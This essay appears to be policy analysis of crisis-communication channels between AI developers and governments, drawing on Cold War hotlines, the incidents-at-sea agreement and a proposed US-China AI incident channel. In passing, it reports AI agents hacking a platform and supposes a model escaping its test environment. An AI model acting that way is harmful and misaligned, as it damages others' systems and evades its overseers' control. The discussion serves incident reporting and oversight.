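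Talking more does not change whether either side will want to break a promise next year. Developers and agencies need arrangements that penalize or prevent broken promises, such as a contract that a court will enforce or a test of every new model before use. They are better placed than the states Fearon describes, because courts can enforce their agreements. However, courts are slow and often defer to the government on national security. A channel can support these arrangements by carrying the notices and test results that show whether each side is keeping its promises.

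### Misperception

The receiver can also misunderstand an honest message. Jervis (1968), in *Hypotheses on Misperception*, argues that decision-makers tend to see what they expect to see, especially when the evidence is ambiguous. On 27 November 1941, Washington told General Short at Pearl Harbor to expect "hostile action", meaning an attack from outside. Short was worried about sabotage and thought the warning was about that. People who have spent a long time drafting a message are especially likely to overestimate how clear it is. In *War and Misperception* (1988), Jervis describes a speech shortly before the Spanish-American War in which President McKinley gave Spain what he considered a strong warning over Cuba. The Spanish were mainly worried about American aid to Cuban rebels, so they concentrated on other parts of the speech and passed quickly over the paragraphs he thought vital.

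A standing channel can greatly reduce this kind of error. The two sides can agree in advance what a "grave" flaw means, use a fixed format for warnings, and require the receiver to paraphrase each message back to the sender. These habits take practice, so they are hard to introduce during a crisis.

But a channel can also cause misperceptions. Governments tend to mistake the foreign office they deal with for the whole government. In 1918, the Allies misjudged Japan's plans for Siberia partly because their ambassadors had talked mostly with the foreign minister, who held a minority view. A developer that deals mainly with friendly technical staff at the Commerce Department could misjudge the White House in the same way.

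Jervis suggests that people find it easier to explain away unwelcome evidence when it arrives bit by bit than when it arrives all at once. An official who distrusts a company may therefore explain away a year of small, reassuring messages. An annual review that presents the year's incidents together is more likely to change the official's mind.

Routine dealings may help even if they do not improve understanding. Jervis suspects that states get along more because their dealings are routine and tightly constrained than because their perceptions are accurate. He can only suspect this because scholars have studied conflicts much more than peaceful relations.

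### The cost of backing down in public

Audience costs are the penalty a leader faces for making a public threat or promise and then backing down. In *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, Fearon models a crisis in which these costs grow as the public confrontation continues. The growing costs help each side learn what the other wants, since a leader who was bluffing would probably have backed down sooner, but they also make a settlement harder to accept. Political scientists disagree about how often voters punish leaders for backing down, but an AI developer's chief executive also has to consider how employees and customers would react.

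A private channel lets both sides explore a compromise before they take public positions, but it cannot undo statements they have already made in public. By the end of February, Amodei and Hegseth had both committed themselves in front of large audiences, and friendly emails between Amodei and Michael did not make it easier to back down. Privacy also makes threats harder to believe, because the side making them can easily drop them.

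### When is it worth asking first?

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows when an agency should consult a developer before acting. The agency hears of a flaw in a model and thinks there is a 30% chance that it is serious. Suspending the model needlessly does 10 units of harm, and leaving a serious flaw in place does 100. If the flaw is serious, each day of waiting for the developer's answer does another 20.

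If the agency orders a suspension at once, it is wrong only when the flaw is minor, so the expected loss is 0.7 × 10 = 7. If it asks first and acts on the answer, it loses from wrong answers and from the wait. Suppose answers are right 90% of the time, whether the flaw is grave or minor. The expected loss is then 0.3 × 0.1 × 100 = 3 from missed grave flaws and 0.7 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.7 from needless suspensions, or 3.7 together. Each hour of waiting adds 0.3 × 20 ÷ 24 = 0.25.

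| Agency's choice | Expected cost of mistakes | Expected cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 30 | None |
| Order a suspension at once | 7 | None |
| Ask first, answers right 90% of the time | 3.7 | 0.25 per hour |
| Ask first, answers right 80% of the time | 7.4 | 0.25 per hour |

If the answer is 90% accurate, asking first reduces the expected loss by 3.3 units before counting the loss from waiting, so it is the better choice if the answer comes within about 13 hours. At 80% accuracy, asking is worse than ordering a suspension at once, even if the answer is instant, because an assurance that the flaw is minor still leaves nearly a 10% chance that it is grave, and suspending the model still has the lower expected loss.

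Speed and credibility are therefore separate requirements. A duty officer who picks up within a minute doesn't help if the agency cannot rely on the answer, and even a perfect answer is too late after 28 hours. The kind of error also matters. If answers are still right 90% of the time but every mistake is a false assurance that a grave flaw is minor, the expected loss from mistakes is 0.1 × 100 = 10, which is more than the loss from ordering at once. Developers are likely to err in that direction because they want to keep their products on sale, so an agency has good reason to want an independent tester.

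In the model, the agency cares equally about every harm, but officials may expect much more blame for a missed danger than for a needless suspension. The model also omits the effect of an order on later cooperation, and it takes the 0.3 as given, though the two sides may disagree about that number most of all.

It also leaves out the option of pausing the model while somebody checks the flaw. If the 10 units represent an eighteen-day suspension and the cost is spread evenly, a needless one-day pause costs about 0.6. Pausing for a day and then following a 90% reliable answer would have an expected cost of about 4.1, much less than ordering the full suspension. In practice, the first hours of a shutdown probably do disproportionate damage, because customers are in the middle of their work. A short pause could still be worthwhile if both sides trusted that it would end on time.

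### Disputes about facts, intentions and terms

These causes suggest a rough way to sort disputes by what would settle them.

| Dispute about | Typical question | What a channel can do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | How dangerous is this flaw? | Bring evidence and testers together quickly | Make an uncheckable claim believable |
| Intentions | Will the supplier tamper with a later model? | Explain past conduct and build a record | Guarantee future conduct |
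| Terms | Which uses may the supplier forbid? | Help the sides look for a compromise in private | Make them want the same thing |

The June dispute was mainly about facts and partly about terms, since the two sides disagreed about when a flaw justifies taking a model offline. If the two sides had already agreed on who would run a joint test, it could have started on the night of Amazon's call.

The Pentagon dispute began over terms but came to be about intentions. Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that the California judge saw no meaningful threat to national security in Anthropic's products. Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the D.C. Circuit majority, applying a different statute, held that the Department had "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might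 manipulate Claude's design to stop it from performing national-security functions. Judges disagreed even after months of written argument, so a phone call would probably not have settled the matter. It could have corrected the Department's mistake about models already installed in its systems, but it would not have removed the Department's fear about future ones.

Even a dispute about terms usually leaves some room for a settlement because, as Fearon observes, most issues have several parts that the sides can trade against one another. Powell (2006) argues that when an issue seems impossible to divide, the real obstacle is a commitment problem. Anthropic's offer to help the Department move to another supplier might have led to a settlement in which neither side gave up its principle. A channel could have carried that offer to more people, but Hegseth would still have had to prefer it to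 making an example of the company.

Sorting disputes this way shows where a channel might help, but it does not predict how any single dispute will end. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining an individual war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. A good channel should make needless drastic measures less frequent, but nobody can be sure it would have prevented a particular one.

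### Can a channel make a dispute worse?

A faster channel also carries threats faster, but officials can threaten a company without a standing channel. By Anthropic's account, they delivered June's 90-minute ultimatum in an ordinary call. The company lacked a quick way to get the evidence and respond to it. Warnings can also sound like threats. In 1973, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev told President Nixon that the situation in the Middle East was unacceptable. Jervis thinks the Soviets may have believed they were meeting their obligation to consult about dangers to peace, but the Americans heard a threat. After war broke out that autumn, the Americans complained that the Soviets had given no warning. An agreed format that keeps warnings separate from demands would reduce this risk.

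The objection about delay is more serious. A developer that knows its product has a grave flaw may keep the agency talking while it continues to sell the product, much as Bethmann Hollweg used the mediation proposal. In the worked example, a full day of stalling adds an expected loss of 6 units, nearly twice the 3.3 that asking saves when answers are right 90% of the time. An agency should therefore set a time limit when it asks, and keep its power to act without an answer. The limit also gives an honest developer a reason to reply quickly. A dishonest one can still use up the whole period, so the limit should be shorter when the possible harm is greater.

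## When have hotlines worked, and when did nobody answer?

Rival governments have kept permanent direct lines to each other since 1963. Some have carried urgent messages during a war, and others have gone unanswered when they were needed.

The first hotline grew out of the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war. On the afternoon of 26 October, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, sent a long, conciliatory letter to the US embassy in Moscow. The last part of the text reached Washington about eleven hours later. By the next morning Moscow radio was broadcasting a second letter with tougher terms, and President Kennedy's advisers had to guess which of the two reflected Soviet policy. The Soviet embassy in Washington sent coded telegrams home through a Western Union messenger who collected them by bicycle.

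The idea of a direct link had been around since at least 1958 but had made no progress, according to *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020), a history written for the Stanley Center for Peace and Security. After the crisis, the United States proposed a link in December 1962, the Soviet Union accepted in April, the two signed a memorandum on 20 June 1963, and the link began working on 30 August, less than nine months after the proposal. They were deadlocked on most other arms control questions, but they could agree on this one because neither wanted an accidental war and installing a teleprinter didn't require either to give up weapons or secrets.

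### How the Moscow link works

The Washington–Moscow hotline has always carried text, although it is popularly imagined as a red telephone. A leader who reads a message has time to think and consult before replying, and cannot mistake an interpreter's tone for anger. Each side writes in its own language, and the receiving side translates. In 1963 the main circuit ran by cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup.

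Staff at both ends of the Washington-Moscow hotline work around the clock. They send a test message every hour, the Americans on even hours and the Russians on odd ones. The messages are deliberately harmless, such as passages from novels or encyclopaedias. The tests show that the equipment works and keep a trained translator at the machine.

The *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) requires each government to keep its end of the link running continuously and to deliver incoming messages promptly to its head of government. The second duty is easy to neglect. When the first crisis message arrived in 1967, the US terminal was in the Pentagon. Robert McNamara, then the defence secretary, later said that technicians still had to extend the line to the White House.

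The American negotiators wanted to reserve the link for emergencies. *Hot Line Agreement (1963)* quotes the US position, which gives the example of a military crisis that threatens one of the two states and moves too fast for normal consultation. That restriction suits heads of government, who should not have to read messages about minor incidents.

Engineers have replaced the equipment several times, adding satellites in 1978, fax machines by 1986 and email in 2008. Miller notes a persistent worry that the link might fail in the nuclear exchange it was supposed to prevent. AI developers have a smaller version of this problem, because a company that discovers an intruder in its network should not report the break-in through email that the intruder may be reading.

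### Twenty messages in six days

Leaders first used the link in a serious crisis during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. Washington backed Israel, Moscow backed Egypt and Syria, and each feared its friends would drag it into a fight with the other. The leaders exchanged twenty messages while trying to arrange a ceasefire.

One message on 8 June worked as the hotline's designers had hoped. Israeli forces had mistakenly attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and the US Navy was sending carrier aircraft to the scene. Soviet forces in the Mediterranean would see the planes heading for the war zone, so President Lyndon Johnson told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that they were going only to investigate. Nobody knows what Moscow would have done without the message, but it was short, it concerned something the Soviets could watch for themselves, and Johnson had nothing to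 gain from lying about it.

Two days later the same link made things worse. Johnson had passed on assurances that the fighting in Syria was stopping, but he did not control Israel, which kept advancing. Kosygin complained that the American information was "not borne out" and warned that unless Israel stopped within hours, the Soviet Union might take military action and the two powers might clash, leading to "a grave catastrophe". Johnson answered by ordering the Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast. The crisis then eased, partly, as Miller points out, because Israel had finished capturing the Golan Heights and was ready to stop.

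The hotline also had drawbacks. Miller cites research by Eszter Simon and Agnes Simon, who found that leaders overlooked an important meeting between diplomats in 1967 because hotline messages reached them faster than ordinary reports. They also note that neither side used the hotline as tension rose in the weeks before the war, when a message might have done more good. Later leaders used it to apply pressure. Henry Kissinger recalled sending a hotline message during the India–Pakistan war of 1971 "to keep up the pressure" on Moscow, and Jimmy Carter said he used it to send the toughest message of his presidency, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

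### The office that kept sending notices

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow. Supporters had wanted an institution where experts would talk regularly, below the level of presidents. The centres opened in 1988, staffed around the clock, and gradually became the route for the notifications that arms-control treaties require. Most are dull reports that one side has moved a missile, converted a bomber or scheduled a test launch.

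Under New START, the 2010 treaty that limited long-range nuclear weapons, the United States and Russia exchanged more than 25,000 notifications between February 2011 and early 2023, or about six a day. This gave staff constant practice and gave each side thousands of statements to compare with its own satellite images and inspection findings.

Most of this traffic ended when the politics changed. Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023 and stopped sending the treaty's notifications, and the United States began withholding most of its own that June. The treaty expired in February 2026. But both governments said in 2023 that they would keep giving notice of long-range missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement.

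The centres have also been useful outside their legal duties. In November 2024 Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The 1988 agreement does not cover missiles of that range, but the Kremlin's spokesman said Russia had sent an automatic warning to the American centre 30 minutes before the launch. The Pentagon confirmed that it had received notice shortly beforehand. The warning served Russia's own interests, since American radar operators might otherwise have wondered whether the missile carried a nuclear warhead.

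So the messages that continued after the breakdown were the ones that protected the sender. A developer and an agency could probably count on similar messages even during a lawsuit. For example, a company about to run a large test of its models' hacking skills has good reason to tell a cybersecurity agency that the strange traffic is its own. A report of the company's own mistake is more like a treaty notification, and the company would need to be under some obligation to send it.

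### Calls that nobody took

The record between Washington and Beijing is much worse. The two governments set up a presidential hotline in 1998, and their defence ministries added a telephone link ten years later. Lim and Kok (2026) recall in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American aircraft accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

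On 1 April 2001 a US Navy EP-3 surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane made an emergency landing on the island. American diplomats and officers spent hours telephoning Chinese officials who did not pick up or call back, and China held the crew of 24 for eleven days. On 4 February 2023, just after an American fighter had shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon off South Carolina, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a call with his counterpart, Wei Fenghe. China declined, and its defence ministry later said the Americans had not created a proper atmosphere for dialogue.

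Slow authorization probably explains much of China's silence in 2001. A Chinese officer who picks up before the Communist Party's leaders have settled on a position has nothing safe to say, so it is wiser not to answer. But slow authorization does not explain what happened in 2023, when the ministry declined the call and gave a political reason.

One reason not to answer is that doing so can look like accepting the caller's version of events. Washington wanted to treat the balloon's destruction as an incident for two professional militaries to manage. Beijing considered it an offence for which the Americans should be held accountable, and a calm conversation the same day would have weakened that complaint. China also objects to American surveillance flights near its coast, and a dependable line makes them less dangerous to carry out. Chinese officials have compared such safety arrangements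 to giving a seat belt to a reckless driver. If fear of an accident restrains the other side, refusing to answer helps preserve that restraint.

That policy is risky but not irrational, and better equipment would not change it. Chinese officers do talk when they see a benefit. In October 2020, General Mark Milley, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, called General Li Zuocheng because intelligence suggested that China feared an American attack. Li took the call, and Milley told him no attack was coming.

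North Korea has gone further and used its telephone lines as a signal. The two Koreas opened their first line in 1971, and in calm periods officials call each other twice a day, often only to confirm that the line works. The North stopped answering in 1976, 1980, 2010, 2013, 2016 and 2020, among other years. In 2020 it blamed leaflets that activists in the South had sent across the border, and a week after cutting the lines it blew up the two governments' shared liaison office. It restored contact in July 2021, ignored calls two weeks later because of a US–South Korean military exercise, answered again in October, and went silent in April 2023.

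Daily calls did not stop North Korea from going silent on these lines. If anything, they made its silence more noticeable and so more useful as a protest. But in October 2024, while still ignoring the South, its army telephoned the American-led United Nations Command to say that it was about to fortify the border, explaining that it wanted to prevent misjudgement and accidental conflict. Calling the Command let the army give this warning without seeming to make up with Seoul.

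A developer or an agency may also come to see answering as a concession. Judge Lin's ruling against the Pentagon drew on Emil Michael's continued talks with Dario Amodei while the government was punishing Anthropic, so a government lawyer might now advise an official to stop replying once a designation is under way. A company's lawyers could easily give the same advice. The two sides could reduce this problem by agreeing beforehand that answering a call is not an admission, though they would also have to settle whether a court may later see what was said.

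### India and Pakistan in May 2025

The directors of military operations in India and Pakistan have had a hotline since 1971, and they or their staffs normally speak every week. In February 2021 they used it to renew a ceasefire along the disputed border in Kashmir. A line between the two foreign ministries was set up in 2004 to reduce nuclear risks, but Miller cites a description of it as moribund.

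On 7 May 2025 India struck targets in Pakistan in response to a massacre of tourists in Kashmir. The Indian director, Lieutenant General Rajiv Ghai, said afterwards he had tried to contact his counterpart to explain the strikes. By his account, Pakistan brusquely refused the request and said a severe response was coming. Four days of missile, drone and artillery attacks followed.

At 3:35 pm Indian time on 10 May, the Pakistani director, Major General Kashif Abdullah, called Ghai. They agreed to stop all firing on land, at sea and in the air from 5 pm. Both sides reported violations that night, but the ceasefire held, and the two officers spoke again on 12 May.

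President Trump announced the ceasefire before either government and said the United States had mediated it. Pakistan thanked him, but India insisted that the two armies had settled the matter directly. American officials had certainly been calling both capitals, and both armies may have felt they had done enough damage to claim success. Those pressures probably led to the decision to stop. The hotline let two officers who could give the orders agree on a precise time and a list of things to stop. Without it, the governments would have needed an intermediary to carry the details, and people could have died in the meantime.

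The same line between the same two men had failed on 7 May, and it worked once both governments wanted to stop.

A hotline also doesn't help if the side that knows about an accident doesn't call. On 9 March 2022, India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile that landed in Pakistan. India publicly acknowledged the mistake two days later, and Pakistan complained that it should have been told immediately. Embarrassment or confusion about what had happened may explain the delay, and both would tempt an AI developer to wait if its model escaped its test environment.

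### The US–China channel for AI incidents

The United States and China may set up a hotline for AI incidents. On 20 September 2026, after talks in New York with Vice Premier He Lifeng, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. ABC News' *Bessent* (2026) reported that China's state news agency said only that the two men had discussed AI issues. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the proposal left out American export controls on AI chips and that Beijing had not yet accepted it a day later.

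By the end of that week the two presidents had met in Washington and both governments had announced an agreement. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which are nearly identical on the main point, an agreement to establish a bilateral communication channel for incidents. The White House text uses "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for the technology, where the Chinese text has "AI". Both governments also promised a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the White House expecting its next session by November and the Chinese government in November.

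Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. Their article came out on the same day as the White House statement, so they may not have seen it. Both accounts can still be true, because an announcement that two governments will build a channel is much less than a signed memorandum with an annex. *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in a speech on 10 November, Bessent still spoke of the channel as a plan.

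| | Moscow–Washington link | US–China AI incident channel |
|---|---|---|
| From proposal to agreement | Six months | Less than a week |
| Start of operation | Ten weeks after signing | None announced by late November 2026 |
| Who receives messages | The head of government, through duty staff | Not public |
| When to send one | A military emergency too fast for normal diplomacy | A "serious" incident involving either side's models, with no public threshold |
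| Form of messages | Text in the sender's language | Not public |
| What the receiver must do | Deliver the message promptly | Not public |

The undecided terms are the hard part. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) cites a warning by Christopher LaRoche, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that without shared criteria one government could misread a technical accident as an attack. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by 玉渊谭天, a social-media account linked to China's state broadcaster, also lists what remains to be settled: which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what happens to a side that fails to report. Bessent has said nothing publicly about the last item, which would be the most difficult because penalizing a side for not reporting requires a way to discover incidents it has hidden.

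Bessent said in September that officials would discuss protocols for incidents at their next meeting in Shenzhen, according to *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026). The presidents met there on 19 November. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says that President Xi Jinping called for more communication about AI safety risks but does not mention the channel. Five days later, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still said the next dialogue was due that month. No public report of a session had appeared by early December.

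Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told Lim and Kok that such a mechanism does not need strategic trust, only an admission that both countries are vulnerable. The Moscow link supports that view. But in 1963 each superpower's military controlled the weapons its leader was discussing, while AI incidents will often start inside companies. Manoj Harjani, a research fellow in Singapore, noticed that the proposal had no role for the private sector. In July 2026 a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. If an American developer's agents did something similar to a Chinese company, the US government could warn Beijing only after the developer had found the problem and told someone in Washington with access to the channel. If the developer and the government communicated slowly or mistrusted each other, the warning to Beijing would be delayed too.

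The choice of negotiators raises a similar difficulty, because Bessent and He handle economic policy and the AI talks grew out of trade talks. An alert about a runaway model would have to reach cybersecurity and military staff within hours, and neither government has said how that would happen. Separately, the two militaries are working on a memorandum about crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

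### Can anyone show that a hotline prevented a war?

The United States and Russia have had a hotline since 1963 and have not fought a nuclear war, but this is weak evidence that the hotline works. To illustrate with invented numbers, if each serious crisis carried a 2% chance of war without a hotline and a 1% chance with one, the hotline would halve the danger. Yet the chance of having seen no war after twenty crises would be about 67% without a hotline and 82% with one. A peaceful record would therefore be only about 1.2 times as likely if the hotline works as if it does nothing.

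Comparing pairs of countries does not help much either. Governments set up hotlines when they expect trouble, which makes hotlines look useless, and also when they have already decided to avoid war, which makes them look effective. They also use hotlines in the worst crises. A researcher who found more fighting between states with hotlines would therefore learn little about whether hotlines work.

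It is more useful to follow individual messages and ask whether anyone acted differently because of them. Even then, people can mean different things by success. In *Close Calls*, Taylor and Bean (2022) found several competing ideas of "communication" in what institutions have written about nuclear hotlines. A message may arrive but not be understood, or a leader may understand it and attack anyway. Johnson understood Kosygin's threat of 10 June 1967, but responded by moving a fleet.

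The cases above give good evidence that a line with trained staff can deliver a message quickly, and fairly good evidence that it can clear up a specific ambiguity or settle the details of a ceasefire that both sides want. They give little evidence that a line makes a hostile government more willing to talk. The cases also come disproportionately from crises whose records were later declassified or whose participants claimed credit, so they probably leave out failures and lower-level successes that were never publicized.

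Disputes between developers and agencies should be easier to study than nuclear crises because they are more frequent and much less destructive. A log of every alert, including those nobody answered, could show within a few years whether a channel had any effect. It would need to record when each answer came and any decision that changed as a result.

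## Why did the 1972 incidents-at-sea agreement last?

Governments keep hotlines for rare emergencies, but American and Soviet warships met at sea almost every day of the Cold War. In 1972 the two countries agreed on rules for those encounters and on a yearly meeting of their navies to discuss violations. The agreement was still in place with Russia in December 2023, nearly two years into the full-scale war in Ukraine, according to the naval historian David Winkler, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute.

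### Collisions in the 1960s

In the mid-1960s the Soviet Navy began to challenge American carrier groups on every ocean. Soviet crews aimed weapons at American ships, fired flares, shone searchlights into their crews' eyes and manoeuvred dangerously close while carriers were launching aircraft or taking on supplies. Soviet officers, in turn, complained about American jets that flew low over their ships, and Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, who later headed the US Navy, conceded that "it took two to play the game", as Winkler recounts in the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Conflict and Cooperation* (1996).

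On 10 May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with a Soviet destroyer in the Sea of Japan, and the next day it collided with another. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, suggested that the United States consider letting its ships open fire in such cases. President Johnson's administration instead proposed talks on safety at sea in April 1968. A month later a Soviet bomber flying past the carrier *Essex* crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing the bomber's crew. Even so, the Soviet Union did not accept the proposal until November 1970.

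The negotiations took only two sessions of nine days each. Smith's *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* attributes this speed to naval staffs holding practical discussions away from political attention. President Nixon's upcoming visit to Moscow also helped, because leaders like to have something to sign at a summit. Navy Secretary John Warner and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972.

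### How the agreement worked

Captains on both sides promised to obey the international collision regulations, or "rules of the road", which are the rules for passing other ships safely. The agreement added rules for things that merchant ships don't do. A ship watching another had to stay far enough away to avoid any risk of collision. Ships had to keep clear of a carrier launching or recovering aircraft, and they could not simulate attacks, launch objects towards a passing ship or shine lights on its bridge. Pilots could not perform aerobatics overhead.

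During the first year, the two navies also worked out signals for captains to tell each other what their ships were about to do. Each side had to give notice, usually three to five days ahead, of any planned action that could endanger ships or aircraft, according to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists.

When something went wrong, the navies exchanged information through their naval attachés, the officers posted to each country's embassy. A complaint could reach the other navy without passing through two foreign ministries. Winkler's dissertation, *Cold War at sea*, compares this channel with the diplomatic notes the two governments had exchanged since the 1940s, and finds that the navies' channel did more to change how crews behaved.

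Admirals from both sides met once a year, alternating between Washington and Moscow, to review the incidents. Vice Admiral John Weinel, who led the Americans at the first review in May 1973, told his team not to posture or try to learn secrets, and to accept that the Russians might sometimes be right. Winkler (2016), in *Trust Began with a Lie*, reports that the meeting led to a protocol extending the ban on simulated attacks to merchant ships.

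The reviews changed how both navies behaved. In 1983 Navy Secretary John Lehman told reporters that when a type of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next meeting "and those practices stopped". The Soviets objected to how American fighters closed in on their bombers, and the Americans changed their procedures (Winkler, 2022, *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*).

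### Why the agreement set no minimum distance

The Soviet negotiators wanted a fixed distance that ships and aircraft would have to keep from each other. The Americans refused, partly because US naval intelligence wanted to keep observing Soviet ships from close up. It argued that the Soviets already had an advantage, since American warships made hundreds of foreign port calls where visitors could come aboard, while Soviet ships were much harder to see. American officials also worried that a fixed distance would set a bad precedent for the ongoing law of the sea negotiations.

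The Soviets gave way on fixed distances but kept raising the subject at later reviews. American participants told Winkler that the proposal had probably been an honest attempt to deal with a real safety problem. Russian officials were still asking for fixed distances in 2016 and 2017.

Richard Moss of the US Naval War College, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute in 2018, thinks those who wanted a fixed minimum distance may now have a point. Modern sensors have reduced the need to come close, and radar and satellite navigation make distances easy to measure. In April 2016 two Russian attack jets made several low passes over the destroyer *Donald Cook* in the Baltic. American captains have a duty to defend their ships against hostile intent, and a captain in that position has seconds to decide whether a low pass shows such intent. A fixed minimum would make that decision easier.

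In 1972, though, insisting on a number could have meant no agreement at all. The general wording left room for disputes, but the navies could discuss them at a meeting every year. Similarly, if a developer and an agency cannot agree on how serious a jailbreak must be before a model goes offline, they could start with a short list of things both consider unacceptable and settle the harder cases as they arise.

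### How much did incidents fall?

Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, reports that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years. He takes these figures from a 2009 article by Eric McVadon, a retired admiral, and does not define an incident. According to Bogart's review, Winkler's *Incidents at Sea* lists only about 250 adversarial encounters from 1945 to 1972. At 100 a year, it would take only two and a half years to reach that total, so the two counts must use different definitions. Lehman observed in 1985 that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. Incidents clearly became rarer, but the 60% drop in Pedrozo's figures does not deserve much weight.

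Incidents may have fallen for reasons other than the agreement. Relations between the two governments improved in the early 1970s, and both may have told their captains to be more careful anyway. Governments also tend to sign safety agreements after unusually bad years, when some improvement is likely whatever they do. Finally, incidents can fall because ships meet less often, so a count of incidents means little without a count of encounters. If ships met 1,000 times a year before the agreement and 400 times afterwards (invented numbers), and incidents fell from 100 to 40, each meeting would be as dangerous as before.

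Fewer encounters are an unlikely explanation, however, because the Soviet Navy was becoming more ambitious in the 1970s. During the Arab–Israeli war of October 1973, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean without a serious incident between them, which Pedrozo attributes partly to the agreement.

The best evidence comes from cases where one navy complained and the other changed its behaviour. On 1 September 1983 the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner, KAL 007, near Sakhalin. Soviet ships then harassed the American and Japanese vessels searching for the wreckage. The United States protested through the agreement's procedure. Admiral Sylvester Foley, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet, summed up the message as "if the Incidents at Sea Agreement means anything, cut it out", and said that the Soviets did. At the next review they discussed their conduct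 openly. Relations between the two governments were terrible at the time, so a general improvement in relations cannot explain the change.

The historian Yuan Zhang argues that both governments cared mainly about reducing incidents in ways that suited their other military aims, and that the agreement changed the form of their confrontation without easing the tension. That is probably true, but the new form was much safer. Two navies can remain rivals for decades if they complain to each other about near misses instead of repeatedly ramming each other, which could lead to war.

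### Why both navies kept to it

In 1985 the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones called the agreement a quiet success for arms control. The usual explanations for its success are the navies' shared professional interests, the lack of publicity, the simple rules and each side's ability to respond in kind.

Neither navy wanted to lose a ship because of one reckless officer. In 1971 a senior Soviet captain told an American negotiator that his navy had put men in their early thirties in command of its new missile cruisers because they, unlike older officers, had trained on the new weapons. He feared that some of them lacked the necessary maturity and ship-handling skill. The Soviet merchant fleet had also grown quickly, and its ships would be easy targets if harassment escalated.

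The Soviet Navy had a further motive that had little to do with safety. It ranked low among the Soviet armed services but was the only one with a direct relationship with its American counterpart. Edward Melanson, a veteran of the US delegation, thought the Soviet admirals valued the agreement because it set them apart from the other services. They therefore had their own reasons to protect it when Soviet and American leaders were barely speaking. At the 1980 review, the first after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, they kept pointing out that the navy had not carried out the invasion.

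These accounts of Soviet motives come almost entirely from Americans. McKinney (2019), reviewing Winkler's *Incidents at Sea*, notes that Winkler interviewed or wrote to nearly every important figure on the American side but used almost no Russian sources. Soviet officers may have thought the Americans caused most of the trouble.

The lack of publicity made it easier to admit mistakes. Before 1972, each side's newspapers often carried accusations against the other. Afterwards, the US Navy stamped "FOR US-USSR EYES ONLY" on papers it meant to discuss at the reviews. Peter Schoette, an American diplomat who attended two reviews in the mid-1980s, remembered a Soviet admiral acknowledging that one of his pilots had broken the rules and promising to punish him. The admiral would probably not have done that in public. AI companies and security agencies have similar reasons not to admit errors publicly,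 though secrecy also keeps the public from learning about errors that affect it.

The rules were simple enough for a young officer to remember. Neither side needed inspectors, because a captain can see when another ship shines a searchlight at his bridge. The negotiators also left out subjects that might have delayed or wrecked the talks. The agreement did not limit the size of either fleet, and Smith notes that it excluded submarines at American insistence.

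Finally, each navy could retaliate in kind, often within the same week. Developers and agencies are less evenly matched. An agency can shut a company out of defence work, while a company that cuts off an agency loses a customer and may provoke a government order. Developers may therefore need courts or Congress to provide some of the restraint that the threat of retaliation provided between the navies.

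### When politics interrupted the reviews

In April 1980 the United States accused Soviet ships and aircraft of breaking the agreement six times in eight days around the *Harlan County*, an American ship observing a Soviet exercise in the Barents Sea. Two more incidents followed. Admiral Thomas Hayward, the head of the US Navy, considered postponing the review due in Moscow on 12 May. Pentagon officials were already considering a delay because of Afghanistan.

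M. J. Cifrino, a legal adviser, talked the Americans out of postponing the review. He argued that the Soviets could treat a postponement as a breach and demand to renegotiate the whole agreement. The review also existed so that each side could seek redress for violations, and the Americans now had eight incidents to complain about. The delegation went to Moscow but declined the usual lavish outings. Soviet visitors the following year were taken to the Smithsonian and a home and garden centre in Virginia, whereas their predecessors had toured New York and Newport.

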